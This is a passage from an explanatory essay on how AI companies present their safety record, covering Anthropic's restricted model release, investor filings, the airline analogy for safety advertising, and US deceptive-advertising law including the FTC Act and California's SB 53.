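The case for the announcement is stronger. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and privately reported unrepaired flaws to the people who could fix them. A company that only wanted attention could have got it with much less work and without giving up sales of its best model.

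OpenAI had run its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity since February and expanded it shortly after the Mythos announcement, which is evidence against the view that the danger was mostly marketing. Altman also runs Anthropic's closest competitor, so he had a commercial reason to downplay the announcement. By September both companies were warning the public about advanced AI, and ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what each had to gain.

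A warning can attract customers and still be true. Outsiders can check this warning better than most, because maintainers often publish details of a flaw after fixing it. If most of the flaws had turned out to be trivial, Altman's description would look fair. Anthropic could have avoided some of the suspicion by publishing the benchmark results separately.

### What the companies tell investors

Investor filings are a useful check on advertising because American investors can sue over important false statements in them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, presents the company's structure as part of its commitment to safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have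 no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board.

According to the same page, a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The statement "An independent trust elects most of our board" is true, but an advertisement containing only that statement would exaggerate the trust's power.

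Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026) and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026). The length is little evidence of candour, because lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect a company from lawsuits. Chakravorti (*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, 2026) complains that the filing contains little about risks to anyone other than investors. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, making Anthropic sound like a normal company. If he is right, the filing and the company's public warnings give different impressions of the same risk, and one of them must be misleading.

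OpenAI filed confidentially, so the public can't yet make the same comparison. An earlier document for private investors listed geopolitics, lawsuits and the company's dependence on Microsoft among its main risks, according to Fahrutdinov's summary of a CNBC report. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has sole authority over "safety and security decisions" but that the company's articles of incorporation don't define that phrase. It is unclear whether the foundation could insist on another month of testing before a launch if OpenAI's researchers wanted it.

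OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. The change leaves the public with one less promise to hold the company to, though it is weak evidence about how carefully OpenAI works, since a company can test its models thoroughly without promising safety in its mission statement.

Google and Microsoft have warned shareholders about AI for much longer. Microsoft said in its 2018 annual report that "AI algorithms may be flawed", and Alphabet warned in its report for the same year that AI products could raise ethical and legal problems and harm its brands. Both warnings treat harm mainly as a threat to the company. That is normal in a document for investors, but it gives customers little help in judging a product.

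### Whether companies should advertise safety at all

Airlines reportedly avoid advertising that they are safer than one another, and some people think AI companies should do the same. No written code or agreement behind the airlines' norm appears to be public, and some airlines have publicised their places in an annual safety ranking by the website AirlineRatings. A formal agreement not to advertise safety comparisons could be illegal. In 1979 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled against the American Medical Association for restricting advertising by doctors.

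Each airline has good reasons of its own not to advertise its safety. Advertisements about crashes remind passengers of the danger, and a single accident can ruin the campaign. A good record is also weak evidence of safety when accidents are rare. Suppose an average airline has a 10% chance of a fatal accident each year and a safer airline has a 5% chance. The average airline has about a 35% chance of going ten years without one, compared with about 60% for the safer airline. If a passenger initially thought an airline was equally likely to be either type, ten years without a fatal accident should make them only about 63% confident that it's the safer type. An AI company's record of never having caused a catastrophe is similarly weak evidence that it's safe.

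The best argument against advertising safety is that it changes a company's incentives. Once Alder sells itself as the safe choice, sharing its filter with Birch weakens Alder's advertising, and a scandal at Birch helps Alder. Alder's engineers may also become reluctant to publish failures that contradict the advertising. These pressures exist even if safety attracts only a minority of customers.

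Customers can also be harmed when companies don't advertise safety. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know which one gives dangerous medical advice least often, and it can't test every product itself. Without that information it will probably choose on price or convenience, and the company that spent more on safety gains no advantage over its competitors. Air passengers can manage without safety advertisements because regulators license airlines and publish accident investigations, but AI customers have much less oversight of this kind to rely on.

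AI companies should therefore publish test results and answer customers' questions about them, but leave most comparisons with rivals to independent testers. Alder could advertise that its filter did well in a public test and say in the same ad that Birch is allowed to use it. Alder would still get credit for inventing the filter, and it would gain less from Birch's failures. If regulators later set a demanding minimum standard and publish every company's results, safety advertising will become less useful and the airlines' reported habit will make more sense.

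### When a misleading claim breaks the law

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive advertising in the United States. Under a 1983 FTC policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that could affect their choice. A company can therefore break the law with a true statement that leaves out an important fact. It must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and if it says that tests prove the claim, it must have tests that prove it.

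The FTC has applied these rules to an AI safety product. In November 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies, which sells AI scanners to schools, of falsely claiming that they would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. According to the FTC, the scanners missed weapons and stopped pupils who were carrying laptops. Evolv settled, agreeing to make no unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The case was about how the scanners performed in use, so Evolv could not have defended itself by keeping its method secret.

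Vague boasts are much safer legally. In 2000 an appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was opinion on its own, but that Papa John's had made it misleading by using it alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough. Pizza Hut, which had sued, still lost because it had not shown that the slogan affected what people bought. "We are the responsible AI company" is probably opinion too, unless the company backs it with a false statement about its filters. A claim to be safer than a named rival is riskier, because federal law lets competitors sue over false advertising and the rival has a strong incentive to sue.

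California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Its fines apply to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can seek them.

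The ban covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A false claim about protecting teenagers from harmful advice would normally fall under the FTC's authority or other state laws.

Anthropic's change of policy illustrates this. The company treats its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document SB 53 requires and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so it may revise the voluntary policy without breaking the rule about following its framework. But if it told customers that it would pause regardless of its competitors, after deciding otherwise, that could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

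Secret methods make these laws harder to enforce, because a regulator may never learn that an advertised safeguard doesn't work. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees who work on serious safety risks if they report violations. An engineer who knows that their company has switched off a filter it advertises can tell the attorney general without publishing how the filter works.
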